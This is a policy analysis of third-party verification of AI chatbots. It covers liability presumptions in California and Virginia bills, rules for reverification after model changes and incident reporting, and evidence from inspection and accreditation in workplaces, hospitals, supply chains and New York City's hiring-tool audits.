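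A statute can go slightly further and treat verification as evidence of reasonable care. The company can then show the jury the IVO's favourable assessment, and the family might reply that the IVO never tested long conversations full of hints. California chose this option, and Fathom says Connecticut's pilot will work similarly.

A presumption is stronger because it changes who has to prove what. Under the EU's "presumption of conformity", a company that follows an official harmonised standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. A regulator can still show that the product falls short. This presumption concerns compliance with product rules, so it does not settle an injury claim. A legislature can write a similar presumption for lawsuits, so that the court assumes the chatbot company took due care until the family produces evidence that it didn't.

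If verification is a full defence to liability, the company wins by showing that the chatbot was verified when the injury happened, even if the company was careless.

A legislature can also make verification a condition of sale, as the EU does for some biometric systems. This gives the government the most control over a product, but a seller with the required certificate can still lose a lawsuit.

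Virginia offers none of these effects, and neither did its abandoned licensing bills. The Virginia General Assembly's text of a House version protects only the state, its agencies and the people working for them from liability, though BillTrack50 summarised it more broadly as clarifying that there is "no liability for harms caused by artificial intelligence systems". Under that version, the family could still have sued the company, and perhaps the IVO.

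### How California dropped its liability shield

The March 2025 version of California's SB 813 would have given developers, deployers and users of AI systems a full defence against claims for personal injury and property damage. The defence applied if a body designated by the state attorney general had certified the system at the time of the injury. It excluded only intentional misconduct.

Fathom sponsored the bill and told the committee that it was one of the few organisations likely to qualify as a certifier. Twenty-one individuals also supported the bill. A group of academics and civil society experts argued that AI was changing too fast for ordinary agencies to regulate, and that the bill would give companies a reason to meet up-to-date safety requirements.

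Consumer lawyers, children's advocates and technology accountability groups opposed the shield. They warned that a developer could cut corners under commercial pressure and escape liability as long as it did not intend the harm. They also pointed out that the shield would hold even if the certifier had already begun to withdraw the certificate, because the system would still have been certified on the day of the injury.

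The California Chamber of Commerce and the trade groups TechNet and Chamber of Progress also opposed the bill, even though it would have protected their members. The Chamber of Commerce objected to vague terms such as "heightened care" and to the exclusion of industry from the certifying bodies. TechNet wanted the state to use established international standards bodies instead.

The California Senate Judiciary Committee harshly criticised the shield. In its example, a company notices serious safety problems in certified self-driving software but puts the cars on the road anyway, and one of them kills a pedestrian. The family could not have sued the company or the software's developer. The committee also warned that if a certified chatbot encouraged a user's suicide, the shield could prevent the family from suing, even if another bill then before the legislature gave them the right to do so.

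The bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, agreed to replace the defence with a rebuttable presumption of due care that covered only developers. A family could overcome it with admissible evidence that the court found "contrary to the presumption". This wording may have made the presumption fairly easy to overcome, since it did not clearly require the family to disprove due care. The presumption seems to have been dropped from the bill by January 2026. A Senate floor analysis from that month does not list it among the bill's provisions, though a leftover cost estimate still mentions it. TechNet complained in the same analysis that the scheme "lacks clear incentives".

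In July 2026 the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection added the clause that became law. Under it, an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a claim for harm. By then the consumer lawyers were no longer listed as opponents, and Mothers Against Media Addiction was among the supporters.

In the enacted text from GovBuddy, the clause makes it relevant that an audit "has been performed" in accordance with a standard identified under the law, but does not mention whether the system did well. A company could therefore cite a thorough audit even if its system did badly, and the family could ask for the report and use its findings against the company. Some companies may decide it is safer not to commission an audit.

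The Business Software Alliance raised the opposite concern in *SB 813 (McNerney) California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission* (2026), a letter sent two weeks before the signing. It argued that companies might feel forced to buy audits to defend themselves in court, and asked legislators to state that the absence of an audit could not by itself establish negligence. Legislators did not add this statement, but the law states that it creates no liability solely for failing to comply with a standard, which partly addresses the concern.

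### What protection buys and what it costs

Protection would probably lead companies to volunteer for verification, but it is unclear how much protection that would take and how safety would change afterwards. Suppose the chatbot company expects to pay $5 million for one serious injury every five years, an average of $1 million a year. Verification costs $150,000 a year. The company could also buy a better crisis filter for $200,000 a year, which would halve the number of injuries.

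The table assumes that evidence of care would cut payouts by 10% and a presumption would cut them by 40%. All these numbers are invented.

| Legal effect of verification | Expected payouts per year, without the filter | Net gain from volunteering, without the filter | Payouts saved by the better filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1,000,000 | −$150,000 | $500,000 |
| Evidence of care | $900,000 | −$50,000 | $450,000 |
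| Presumption of care | $600,000 | $250,000 | $300,000 |
| Full defence | $0 | $850,000 | $0 |

Under the full defence, the company would volunteer for verification but then have no financial reason to buy the filter, unless the IVO required it or the company feared bad publicity. With only an evidence clause, it would buy the filter but not the verification. In this example, only the presumption makes both worth buying. Once the filter has halved payouts to $500,000, the presumption saves another $200,000 a year, which is more than verification costs. If the presumption cut payouts by less than 30%, the company would buy only the filter, so the result depends heavily on how courts apply the presumption.

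The Judiciary Committee also warned that the full defence would give deployers a reason not to look for problems. Only intentional misconduct would defeat the defence, and knowing about a danger could make the resulting harm look intentional. A monitoring scheme needs companies to look for problems.

How much injured people lose depends on how often verdicts are wrong. If eight of 84 verified products do not meet the requirements, a full defence bars claims from people hurt by those eight as well as from people hurt by the other 76. A presumption still lets them bring a claim, but they have to find evidence, and the company and the IVO hold most of it. The records that Virginia's bill required IVOs to keep would help only if a court ordered the IVO to hand them over.

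If a legislature wants to reward verification, a rebuttable presumption is probably the best of these options. It should cover only the version and risk that the IVO verified. The company should also lose the presumption if it hid information from the IVO or kept the chatbot running unchanged after learning of a serious flaw. California similarly limits another defence. Under the law reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 316*, a company cannot escape a claim by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously, but it can still dispute foreseeability or argue that someone else was at fault.

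### Can anyone sue the assessor?

The IVO might be liable. The chatbot company can sue it for not doing the work their contract promised, unless the contract limits such claims, as professional firms' contracts often do. Someone who merely relied on the verdict would find it harder to make a claim.

Two California cases suggest how a court might approach a claim against a verifier by someone who relied on its assessment. In *Bily v. Arthur Young* (1992), the state's supreme court held that investors generally could not sue a company's auditor for ordinary negligence, but that people whom the auditor meant to influence with its report could sue for negligent misrepresentation. In *Hanberry v. Hearst* (1969), a woman slipped in new shoes that carried the *Good Housekeeping* seal of approval. An appeals court let her pursue a claim for negligent misrepresentation against the magazine's publisher.

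A parent who chose the chatbot because it displayed an IVO's badge would resemble the woman with the shoes. A teenager who never noticed the badge would have a weaker claim of this kind. An insurer or school district might have a stronger claim than either if the IVO knew that the insurer or district would rely on its report. *Bily* concerned financial losses, and a court may be more willing to allow a claim for physical injury. Courts in other states could decide differently.

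SB 813 and AB 1405 both let the state remove a bad assessor, but neither appears to settle whether assessors should face further consequences. In a letter about AB 1405, the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and two other trade associations argued that auditors should face "reputational and legal consequences" for misconduct and negligence.

A right to sue an IVO is worth little if the IVO cannot pay damages. An IVO that charges $150,000 for an assessment might be unable to meet a single $5 million claim, so a licensing authority should require it to carry insurance.

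Legislators also need to consider the protections together. An early version of SB 813 would have shielded the company, a federal discussion draft of June 2026 would shield IVOs from most suits, and Virginia's House bill would have shielded the state. There is an argument for each, but a legislature that adopted all three would leave the injured family with almost nobody to sue.

### Insurance, public procurement and customer contracts

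Businesses can attach consequences to a verification without a statute. An insurer could refuse to cover an unverified chatbot, charge less for a verified one, or exclude any risk that the IVO did not test. CSIS found that insurers hesitate to cover AI partly because they cannot tell whether a client's safeguards are real, and a good verification report would help them judge this.

Some companies already combine assessment with insurance. Armilla, a Canadian firm, began offering cover through Lloyd's of London in 2025 for losses caused by faulty AI tools. It assesses a tool first, and the policy pays out if the tool later performs worse than expected. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which launched the same year, pairs insurance with its AIUC-1 certificate. Other insurers are pulling back from covering AI. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American policies, made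 optional exclusions for generative AI available from January 2026. If the chatbot company's policy contains such an exclusion, a verification will not restore the cover.

An insurer that also certifies products has a conflict of interest, because it earns premiums from clients that pass. But it also pays claims when it passes a bad product, which should make it more careful than an assessor that collects only a fee.

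FedRAMP, the federal programme that authorises cloud services, usually after an outside security assessment, is the clearest American example of verification in public procurement. In August 2025 the government said it would prioritise authorising AI chat services for federal workers. An agency can learn from FedRAMP authorisation how well a service protects its data, but little about whether the chatbot's answers are safe. A state could test the IVO model without regulating the whole market by requiring verification for the chatbots it buys itself, which would create paying clients for IVOs.

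Private customers can also ask for verification in their contracts. By 2025 Microsoft was asking some suppliers of AI systems for ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, although these do not show that a product is safe. The package that combines AIUC-1 with regular retesting comes closer to showing that.

A school district buying the companion chatbot has bargaining power that a parent downloading the app lacks, so it could ask for more than either certificate provides. Its contract could require the full assessment report, a warning before any model change, notice of a suspension within one working day, and the right to end the contract without penalty if the IVO withdraws its verification.

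An outdated verification also puts the company at risk under its insurance and contracts. If the company tells its insurer that the chatbot is verified and then changes the model without saying so, the insurer may have grounds to refuse a claim.

### The chatbot gets a new model

Suppose the IVO verifies the chatbot on 1 March. On 1 June the company replaces the underlying model with a cheaper one but keeps the name, design and badge. On 10 June a family reports that the chatbot encouraged their daughter to hurt herself.

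The verification should have stopped applying to the live product on 1 June. The IVO tested how the old model responded to people at risk, and the new one may respond differently. The company may still have its crisis filter, but the IVO tested that filter on the old model's replies.

Virginia's SB 384 would have required companies to disclose new risks from modifying a verified system, but the text from the Virginia General Assembly did not say which changes ended a verification or how long one lasted. The early version of SB 813 was better on this point because it required each certifier to set the duration of a certificate and "technical thresholds for updates requiring renewed certification". The EU's AI Act requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification", which is roughly an unplanned change that affects compliance or alters the product's purpose.

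A workable rule for the chatbot would depend on what the company changed:

| Change | Effect on the verification | What the IVO retests |
|---|---|---|
| New underlying model, or further training of the old one | Does not cover the new version | The full set of conversations, and the crisis filter with the new model |
| Lower reasoning setting, new standing instructions, or memory of past chats | Suspended for the new configuration | Affected scenarios first, then a fresh sample |
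| Weaker crisis filter | Suspended immediately | The filter and the full set of conversations |
| Launch for teenagers or in another language | Remains valid only for the original market | New scenarios written for the new users |
| New colours or a billing fix | Remains valid | Nothing, but the company logs the change |

The company should report every change to the model, settings or safeguards before making it, and the IVO should decide which row applies. A company that decides for itself will be tempted to call a new model a routine update. The company may also be unaware of some changes, because suppliers sometimes update a model without changing the programming interface. Its contract with the supplier should therefore keep the model version fixed or guarantee advance notice of updates.

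Small changes can also add up. If each of 20 updates raises the rate of harmful replies by 5%, an increase too small for a quick test to detect, the final rate is about 2.7 times the original. An expiry date forces a full retest even if no single update seemed important.

### Retesting before and after the switch

A full retest requires at least roughly 30,000 more conversations, and a company that updates its model every month will not want to pay for that each time.

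The IVO could start by running 3,000 saved conversations on the new model. If the new model gave harmful replies at ten times the permitted rate, this test would catch at least one about 95% of the time, assuming independent conversations and a perfect grader. If the rate were only twice the permitted rate, the test would find no harmful replies about 55% of the time. The test is therefore useful for stopping a disastrous launch, but it cannot justify renewing the verification.

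The safest arrangement is to keep the old model running for at-risk conversations until the new one passes the full test. If the supplier is about to retire the old model, the company can launch the new one without the badge. The IVO can reuse recent findings about staff training and whistleblower policies, which do not change with the model, but the new release should have its own approval record.

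### Reporting the incident

The company should tell the IVO about the family's report within a day, save the conversation, and record which model and settings produced the reply. The IVO can then find out whether the failure came from the version it tested.

If the old model had given the reply, a single incident would not show that the verdict was wrong, because the permitted rate allows about 17 harmful replies a month. In that case, the IVO should look for a pattern and ask why the safeguards failed, and it should withdraw the verification if the true rate is too high or the company refuses to make corrections. Here the reply came from the new model, so the IVO should suspend the badge on the same day and let the company argue its case afterwards. If the company concealed the switch, the IVO should withdraw the verification.

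A few days can matter, because the chatbot has about 55,000 at-risk conversations in ten days. It would give five or six harmful replies in that time at the permitted rate, but about 55 if a new model gave them at a rate of 1 in 1,000.

The public authorities might not hear about any of this for months. Under SB 384, the company would have reported to the IVO, whose regular report to the state was annual and largely anonymised. California's 2025 law on the most advanced models, SB 53, gives developers only 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent threat, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The public can report incidents too, as the Governor of California (2025) announced. But SB 53 is aimed at catastrophic risks and probably wouldn't cover one user's self-harm. A licensing scheme for ordinary chatbots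 should require the IVO to tell the regulator about every serious injury and every suspension within a few days.

Users also need to know when a verification is suspended or withdrawn, but neither Virginia's bill nor SB 813 requires anyone to tell them. Virginia's yearly list of verified systems could have still included the chatbot long after the IVO withdrew its verification. A public register should show the current status of each system, and the badge in the app should link to it. When the IVO suspends a verification, the company should remove the badge and display a short notice saying the self-harm safeguards are under review, with a link to human help. Business customers and insurers should get the same news directly, with the date the verification stopped applying.

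### What the certificate has to name

The dispute over the June injury could depend on the wording of the certificate. If it says only that "the chatbot" is verified, the company can argue that the verification still applied after the switch to a new model. In a state with a liability shield, that argument could defeat the family's claim. The company would have little basis for it if the certificate named the old model.

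| Item | Example | The mistake it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Version | App 4.2, running a named model release | Applying the verdict to a model that the IVO never tested |
| Configuration | Standard reasoning setting, memory off, crisis filter 2.1 | Testing a careful set-up and selling a cheaper one |
| Risk | Harmful replies to users at risk of self-harm, at most 1 in 10,000 | Reading the verdict as covering medical advice or privacy |
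| Market | Adults in the United States, in English | Selling to teenagers on the strength of tests for adults |
| Date | Tested in February 2027, valid from 1 March to 31 August 2027 | Relying on a verdict that predates later changes or attacks |

Most users will never read five lines of detail, so the badge should show the essentials, such as "Verified for self-harm risk, adults only, until August 2027". The register can list the version and configuration, which a customer's lawyer or an insurer can compare with what the company is running. For that comparison, the company has to publish its current version number, and the IVO should check from time to time that the number is correct.

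## Evidence from inspection and certification in other industries

It is hard to test whether certification makes products or workplaces safer, because the companies that seek a certificate may have been safer to begin with. Suppose half of a region's 200 factories are careful and have 2 injuries a year per 100 workers, and the other half are careless and have 6. A new safety certificate attracts 80 careful factories and 20 careless ones, but does not change how any of them work. The certified factories then average 2.8 injuries and the others 5.2. A researcher who compared the two groups would wrongly conclude that the certificate cuts injuries by 46%.

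This problem is called selection bias. Government inspections often have the opposite bias, because inspectors tend to go where there has been an accident or a complaint, which makes inspected workplaces look more dangerous. Many would have improved without a visit, since a more ordinary year usually follows an unusually bad one. According to *OSHA Inspections Low Cost RCT Summary* (2014), from AISP, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, standard comparisons of inspected and uninspected workplaces can be "highly inaccurate". Researchers can adjust for a factory's size and industry, but they have no data on how much its managers care about safety.

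Studies of outside checks deal with this problem in different ways, listed here from the most to the least reliable:

1. Chance decides which organisations face a check, so the groups should be alike at the start. Researchers ran trials of this kind with clinics in Kenya and Tanzania, and with the pollution auditors in Gujarat.
2. Chance or secrecy decides who faces a check or when, but researchers have to build the comparison themselves. Studies of Californian workplaces and of surprise visits to American hospitals did this.
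3. Researchers follow the same organisations over time. This removes lasting differences between them, but not the effect of other changes that happen around the time of the check.
4. Researchers compare different organisations and adjust for the differences they know about. Many studies of hospital accreditation use this design.

### Inspectors who can punish

Some of the best evidence that outside checks prevent injuries comes from California, where the state's workplace safety agency randomly selected some firms in high-injury industries for inspection. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, compared 409 of these firms with 409 similar ones. Inspected firms had 9.4% fewer injuries than expected from the trend at the comparison firms, and the cost of injuries was 26% lower. The true reductions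 could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 18% for injuries and from 8% to 51% for costs. The researchers found no sign that inspections reduced employment or sales, or put firms out of business.

They measured injuries by workers' compensation claims, so a firm could not improve its figures just by impressing the inspector.

In testimony to Congress, Levine (2012) compared the analysis to that of a clinical trial. A later review by the US Department of Labor, *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, gave it only a "moderate" rating. The inspection agency had picked firms at random, but the researchers did not have the list it picked from, so they had to find comparison firms in the same industry and region. Inspectors also had some freedom to skip firms the agency had selected. Injury trends in the two groups were similar before the inspections,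 which makes it less likely that a hidden difference explains the result.

The inspectors were public officials who could penalise firms, so the study is good evidence for random government inspections. It does not show that private verification bought voluntarily by a company would have the same effect.

*Randomized Regulation* (Bedoya, Das and Dolinger, 2023) reports a trial in Kenya that gives stronger evidence of cause and effect. The researchers divided all 1,348 health facilities in three counties into 273 local markets and randomly chose which markets would get a new inspection scheme. Government inspectors scored each facility on a safety checklist and either set a timetable for improvements or recommended closure. Three to eight months after the inspections ended, the research team found that scores were 0.49 standard deviations higher in the inspected markets. The largest gains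 were in infrastructure, equipment and supplies, which cost facilities money. But the researchers had no reliable data on infections or deaths, so they had to assume that better scores meant safer patients.

In some markets, facilities also had to display a letter grade from A to D. The grades had no detectable effect beyond that of the inspections. This is discouraging for schemes that rely on a public badge, although the trial did not test grades without inspections and sanctions.

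SafeCare, a certification programme for clinics, combines assessments with mentoring, training and access to loans instead of punishment. King, Powell-Jackson and colleagues tested it in a randomised trial at private and faith-based facilities in Tanzania (*Effect of a multifaceted intervention to improve clinical quality of care*, 2021). Bedoya and colleagues report that it raised safety scores there by 4.4 percentage points, compared with 8.8 points for similar facilities in their own trial. SafeCare cost more than $8,000 per facility, while the Kenyan inspections cost roughly $300. Another trial, in Nigerian public clinics, found no effect from SafeCare after a year. Comparisons across countries are rough, but these results suggest that inspections backed by the threat of closure can achieve at least as much as certification with support, for far less money.

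### Hospitals that choose their accreditor

Hospital accreditation in the United States is probably the closest existing parallel to a market in IVOs. To receive payments from Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for people over 65, a hospital must pass a review. It can have a state agency do the review, or pay a private accreditor that the federal government has approved. About three-quarters of hospitals choose a private accreditor, and one accreditor, The Joint Commission, has more than 80% of the market.

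*Association between patient outcomes and accreditation in US hospitals* (Lam, Figueroa and colleagues, 2018) compared 3,337 accredited hospitals with 1,063 that had state reviews, using records of 4.2 million admissions. For 15 common medical conditions, 10.2% of patients at accredited hospitals died within 30 days, compared with 10.6% at the others. Death rates after six types of surgery were 2.4% in both groups. Accredited hospitals readmitted slightly fewer medical patients (22.4% against 23.2%), but patients rated them slightly lower (3.2 stars out of five against 3.4).

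Lam and colleagues' conclusion that accreditation is not associated with lower mortality is slightly too strong. The difference for medical patients missed the study's statistical threshold, which was strict because the study tested several outcomes, but if real, it amounts to about four fewer deaths per 1,000 patients at accredited hospitals. However, accredited hospitals tend to have more resources, so selection bias could explain a difference that small. About 93% of state-reviewed hospitals had fewer than 100 beds, compared with 36% of accredited ones, and statistical adjustment may not fully correct for this difference in size.

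In the study, patients did not do clearly better or worse at hospitals that paid a private accreditor than at hospitals inspected by the state. Every hospital had some outside review, so the results do not show what would happen without any.

Pellegrini (2019), in *Study on value of accreditation falls flat on methodology, patient focus*, argues that researchers should measure the outcomes accreditation is designed to improve, and notes that 135 of 170 published studies favoured accreditation or certification. The first point is reasonable, but the count is less persuasive. If most of those studies compared hospitals that sought accreditation with hospitals that didn't, they share the same selection bias, and more studies of that kind would not remove it.

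*Hospital Performance Trends on National Quality Measures* (Schmaltz, Williams and colleagues, 2011) compared accredited and unaccredited hospitals on measures such as whether patients got recommended treatments. Four of the five researchers worked for The Joint Commission, which itself emphasises many measures of this kind. Preparing for accreditation could improve a hospital's results on these measures without helping its patients live longer.

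Reviews of the literature have the same weakness. *The impact of hospital accreditation on the quality of healthcare*, a 2021 systematic review, covers 24 studies of patient outcomes, of which 15 found a benefit and five found none. *Impact of joint commission international accreditation on occupational health and patient safety*, a review by Vuohijoki, Ristolainen and colleagues (2025), covers only studies of hospitals before and after accreditation and leaves out studies that included unaccredited hospitals. This makes it hard to separate the effect of accreditation from improvements that were happening everywhere.

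Competition between accreditors does not seem to have made much difference to patient safety. *Hospital Accreditation Type and Patient Safety Outcomes* (Kayfes, 2026) compared 946 large hospitals accredited by The Joint Commission with 97 accredited by a newer rival, DNV, which visits every year instead of every three. Only one of 24 measures, deaths from heart failure, differed significantly, and chance alone would produce about one such result in that many comparisons. The study did not adjust for differences between the two groups of hospitals, so this is weak evidence, but it gives no sign that either accreditor's hospitals are much safer.

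A 2003 reform in Mexico tied funding to accreditation. Public hospitals had to be accredited to treat patients under a national insurance scheme, which gave state governments access to its funds. Gutiérrez, Rodriguez and colleagues (2024), in *Hospital accreditation in Mexico fails to improve the quality of healthcare*, followed hospitals from 2000 to 2017. In one analysis, deaths at health ministry hospitals rose by 1.28 per 1,000 discharges after accreditation, although one measure of bloodstream infections improved. A second analysis showed no clear change in overall mortality, so the study does not establish that accreditation caused deaths. Neither analysis showed the fall in mortality that the scheme's designers had hoped for. Gutiérrez and colleagues also cite evidence that some hospitals may have passed by sharing equipment and staff with each other.

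### Surprise visits

The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, inspects them without announcing the date. In *Patient mortality during unannounced accreditation surveys at US hospitals*, Barnett, Olenski and Jena (2017) compared patients admitted during an inspection with those admitted to the same hospitals in the three weeks before or after. Across 1,984 hospitals, 7.03% of patients admitted during inspections died within 30 days, compared with 7.21% of the others. After adjustment, the difference was 0.12 percentage points, or about one fewer death per 830 admissions. When the researchers shuffled the inspection dates at random 1,000 times, only about five shuffles produced a fall as large. At major teaching hospitals, the adjusted difference was 0.38 points.

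The inspection visit seems to have protected patients, but the benefit was gone once the inspectors left. It is not clear what staff did differently, since infections and other safety measures did not change. An AI company could similarly review flagged chatbot conversations more carefully while an assessor is in the building. A short visit would then make its normal practice look better than it is.

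The idea that surprise helps inspectors find more problems has less support. A nationwide Danish trial, covered in AHRQ PSNet's *Unannounced versus announced hospital surveys* (2017), randomly assigned hospitals to announced or surprise surveys and found no difference in how well they met the standards. There are still good reasons to worry about announced visits. *Evaluating the Impact of Short-Notice Accreditation Assessment on Hospitals’ Patient Safety* (Scanlan, Flenady and colleagues, 2026) describes hospitals that put their most compliant staff on duty and steer surveyors away from weak areas. Since July 2023, Australia has required short-notice assessments, for which hospitals may get about 48 hours' warning. Scanlan and colleagues are studying the effects at two Queensland hospitals but had no results when they published their plan in April 2026.

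### What makes an auditor report more

In 2012 a fire killed hundreds of people at a factory in Pakistan, weeks after auditors had certified that it met a respected standard for working conditions. Locked emergency exits and barred windows, which the standard forbids, trapped some of the workers. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) investigated why some audits find more problems than others. It analysed 16,795 audits that one large auditing company carried out at 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009. The average audit reported 6.5 violations of rules on matters such as child labour, wages and fire safety.

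Their method compares audits of the same factory, so lasting differences between factories cannot explain the results.

| Feature of the audit | Difference in violations reported |
|---|---|
| The factory or its agent pays, instead of the buyer | 8% fewer |
| The team includes someone who has audited the factory before | 4% fewer |
| All-female team, instead of all-male | 6% more |
| Mixed team, instead of all-male | 7% more |
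| The best-trained auditor has taken seven more courses | About one more violation |
| Unannounced visit | About 3% more, which could be chance |

The effect of payment is smaller than the Gujarat experiment might suggest. This is likely because the buyers, such as clothing brands, nearly always decided which factories to audit and who would pay, so a factory that paid usually couldn't shop around for a more lenient auditor. If so, preventing AI developers from choosing their assessors is more important than preventing them from paying. But the Gujarat researchers changed several rules at once and measured false readings instead of counting violations, so the two results are not directly comparable.

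The 4% drop when an auditor returns supports rotating the individuals on a team, which an organisation that assesses AI could do without giving up a client.

Short and colleagues found that a factory's fourth audit listed almost three fewer violations than its first. Nobody repeated the inspections, so the researchers could count only what auditors reported. The factories may have fixed their problems or learned to hide them. An IVO that finds fewer faults in a chatbot each year will face the same uncertainty unless a second team checks some of its work.

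### Inspecting the auditors

Accounting firms in the United States used to review each other's audits of public companies. After several accounting scandals, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 replaced this system with inspections by a public board. *Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility*, by Gipper, Leuz and Maffett, studies whether the change made financial reports more credible. The new oversight reached companies at different times, depending on their auditor and when their financial year ended, so the researchers could separate its effect from events that affected the whole market at once.

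Researchers found that after the inspections began, investors reacted more strongly to earnings news and trading rose more when companies filed their annual reports. Investors probably trusted the figures more, since they have little reason to trade on figures they consider unreliable.

This is evidence that public oversight of auditors can make their work more trusted. It does not directly show that auditors caught more errors, and investors could have been too trusting. The Gujarat study provides better evidence on accuracy, because researchers checked auditors' readings against their own. Greater public confidence in IVOs would be harmful if their verdicts were no more accurate.

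### Breast implants and the 737 MAX

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, sold breast implants under a European certificate from TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body. PIP filled many of them with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical gel, and hid this from the auditors. French inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010. By then, hundreds of thousands of women around the world had PIP implants.

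The failure was in the examination. TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between November 1998 and November 2008 and announced every visit. In those years it never tested the implants or inspected the business records, which could have shown what PIP was buying. European law did not clearly require either. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records, although they had to act if they saw evidence of a problem.

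EU medical device rules adopted in 2017 require notified bodies to make a surprise visit at least once every five years and to test product samples. Governments must also examine notified bodies more closely before approving them. ISO/IEC 42001 certification has a gap similar to the one these rules address, since it does not include product testing.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) let a unit of Boeing employees approve much of the 737 MAX's design on its behalf. The aircraft had new software called MCAS, which could push the nose down in response to a single sensor. In 2016 Boeing increased the distance MCAS could move the horizontal tail at a time from 0.6 degrees to 2.5, but did not send the FAA a revised safety assessment. Some FAA flight-test staff knew about the change, but key certification engineers later said they did not. Faulty sensor readings triggered MCAS on two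 flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

The FAA's oversight of Boeing failed in two ways: the people doing the checks were not independent enough, and the regulator did not get the information it needed. In a 2016 internal Boeing survey, 39% of responding employees who acted for the FAA reported potential "undue pressure". The FAA could still legally refuse certification, but that power was of little use when the responsible engineers did not know what to look for.

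Congress reformed the system in December 2020 but kept delegation. The FAA must now approve each member of such a unit, and managers may not interfere with the members' work for the agency. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information, including details of systems like MCAS. Before it delegates certain decisions, the FAA must also review important assumptions about how pilots will respond. A state agency that licenses IVOs would need similar rules about what IVOs must report.

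### Which of these conditions AI assessment meets

The studies do not identify a single condition that makes outside checks work, and the evidence is much stronger for some conditions than for others. The table compares these conditions with AI assessment as it stood in early December 2026.

| Condition | Evidence from other industries | Does AI assessment have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Measurable harm, counted independently | Strong reason to want it: injury claims and deaths let researchers see whether checks worked | Partly. Assessors can count harmful replies, but records of injuries to users are poor, and catastrophes are too rare to count |
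| Penalties for bad results | Good: inspections in California and Kenya had sanctions behind them | In some places. The EU can impose fines and order withdrawals, and Illinois can fine developers that break their own frameworks. California's two new laws add no penalty for a bad result |
| Surprise visits | Mixed: hospital deaths fell during surprise visits, but surprise did not clearly help inspectors find more | For public products, yes, because an assessor can sign up as an ordinary user. For unreleased models and internal records, rarely |
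| Checks on the checkers | Good in Gujarat; in accounting, oversight raised investors' confidence | Weak. Authorities monitor some certification bodies, but none of the new American state laws requires routine repeat tests |
| An assessor the company did not choose | Good in Gujarat, though it was part of a package | Rarely. The European Commission can appoint its own experts, but most developers choose their assessor |

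Penalties are probably the easiest of the missing conditions for a legislature to add, but on their own they could make matters worse, because a company that loses sales or money when it fails an assessment has more reason to hide problems or pick a lenient assessor, as the Mexican hospitals' sharing of equipment suggests. Repeat checks should therefore start at the same time as the penalties.

A state could also find out whether verification works before extending it to everyone. It could draw lots to decide which chatbot companies must be verified in the first year and which in the second, so that the companies most confident of passing don't all end up in the first group. At the end of the first year, a separate team would test both groups' chatbots with the same conversations. The team could compare harmful replies, which would be common enough to compare even if serious injuries were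 not.

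## Evidence from audits and outside testing of AI

An outside check on an AI system can have four useful results, and each needs its own evidence. An assessor has found a flaw if someone else can confirm it, for example by rerunning a saved conversation. A developer has fixed the flaw if it no longer appears when someone retests the changed system; the developer's own announcement is weaker evidence. Harm has fallen if fewer people get hurt than would have without the check. To show this, researchers need to compare the system with similar ones that nobody checked. A company has answered for a flaw if the finding led to a consequence for it, such as a fine, a lost contract or a delayed release.

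A company can pay a fine without changing anything, or fix a flaw that was never likely to hurt anyone, so neither a penalty nor a fix is proof that harm was reduced. The public record on AI contains many findings, some fixes, a few penalties and almost no evidence about harm.

### New York City's audits of hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144 was the first law in the United States to regulate automated hiring tools, according to the New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (2026). Since July 2023, an employer that uses such a tool to screen candidates has had to get an independent bias audit every year, post a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, describe the required tests as a minimum set. They work for Eticas, which sells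 software for these audits.

The main test is the "impact ratio". Suppose a tool screens 500 men and 500 women, and recommends 200 of the men (40%) and 150 of the women (30%). The impact ratio for women is 30 ÷ 40, or 0.75. Under a rule of thumb in American discrimination law, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign. Local Law 144 requires the employer to publish the ratio but sets no minimum, so the employer could keep using this tool. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* points out that the city's rules also leave the auditor to decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. An audit can leave out data from certain periods if it discloses this.

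For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators checked the websites of 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 (4.6%) and notices to candidates from 13 (3.3%).

The other employers did not necessarily break the law. Local Law 144 covers a tool only if it substantially assists or replaces a human decision, and the city's rules define this narrowly. The tool's output must be the only factor, count for more than any other factor, or overrule the human's conclusion. An employer whose recruiters read every application alongside the score can decide that its tool is not covered, and it does not have to tell anyone. An outsider who finds no audit therefore cannot tell whether the employer broke the law, uses an exempt tool or uses no tool at all. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance".

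Nearly all the audits they found reported ratios above 0.8. The tools may be fair, but employers with bad results also have good reason not to publish them. Suppose 100 employers commission audits, and 60 get ratios above 0.8. If 15 of those 60 publish their results and only one of the other 40 does, 94% of the published audits will show ratios above 0.8, compared with 60% of all the audits.

In a December 2025 audit, the New York State Comptroller called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found 17, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*. The department had received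 only two complaints about hiring tools. When the auditors made 12 test calls to the city to complain about a hiring tool, staff sent only three to the right place.

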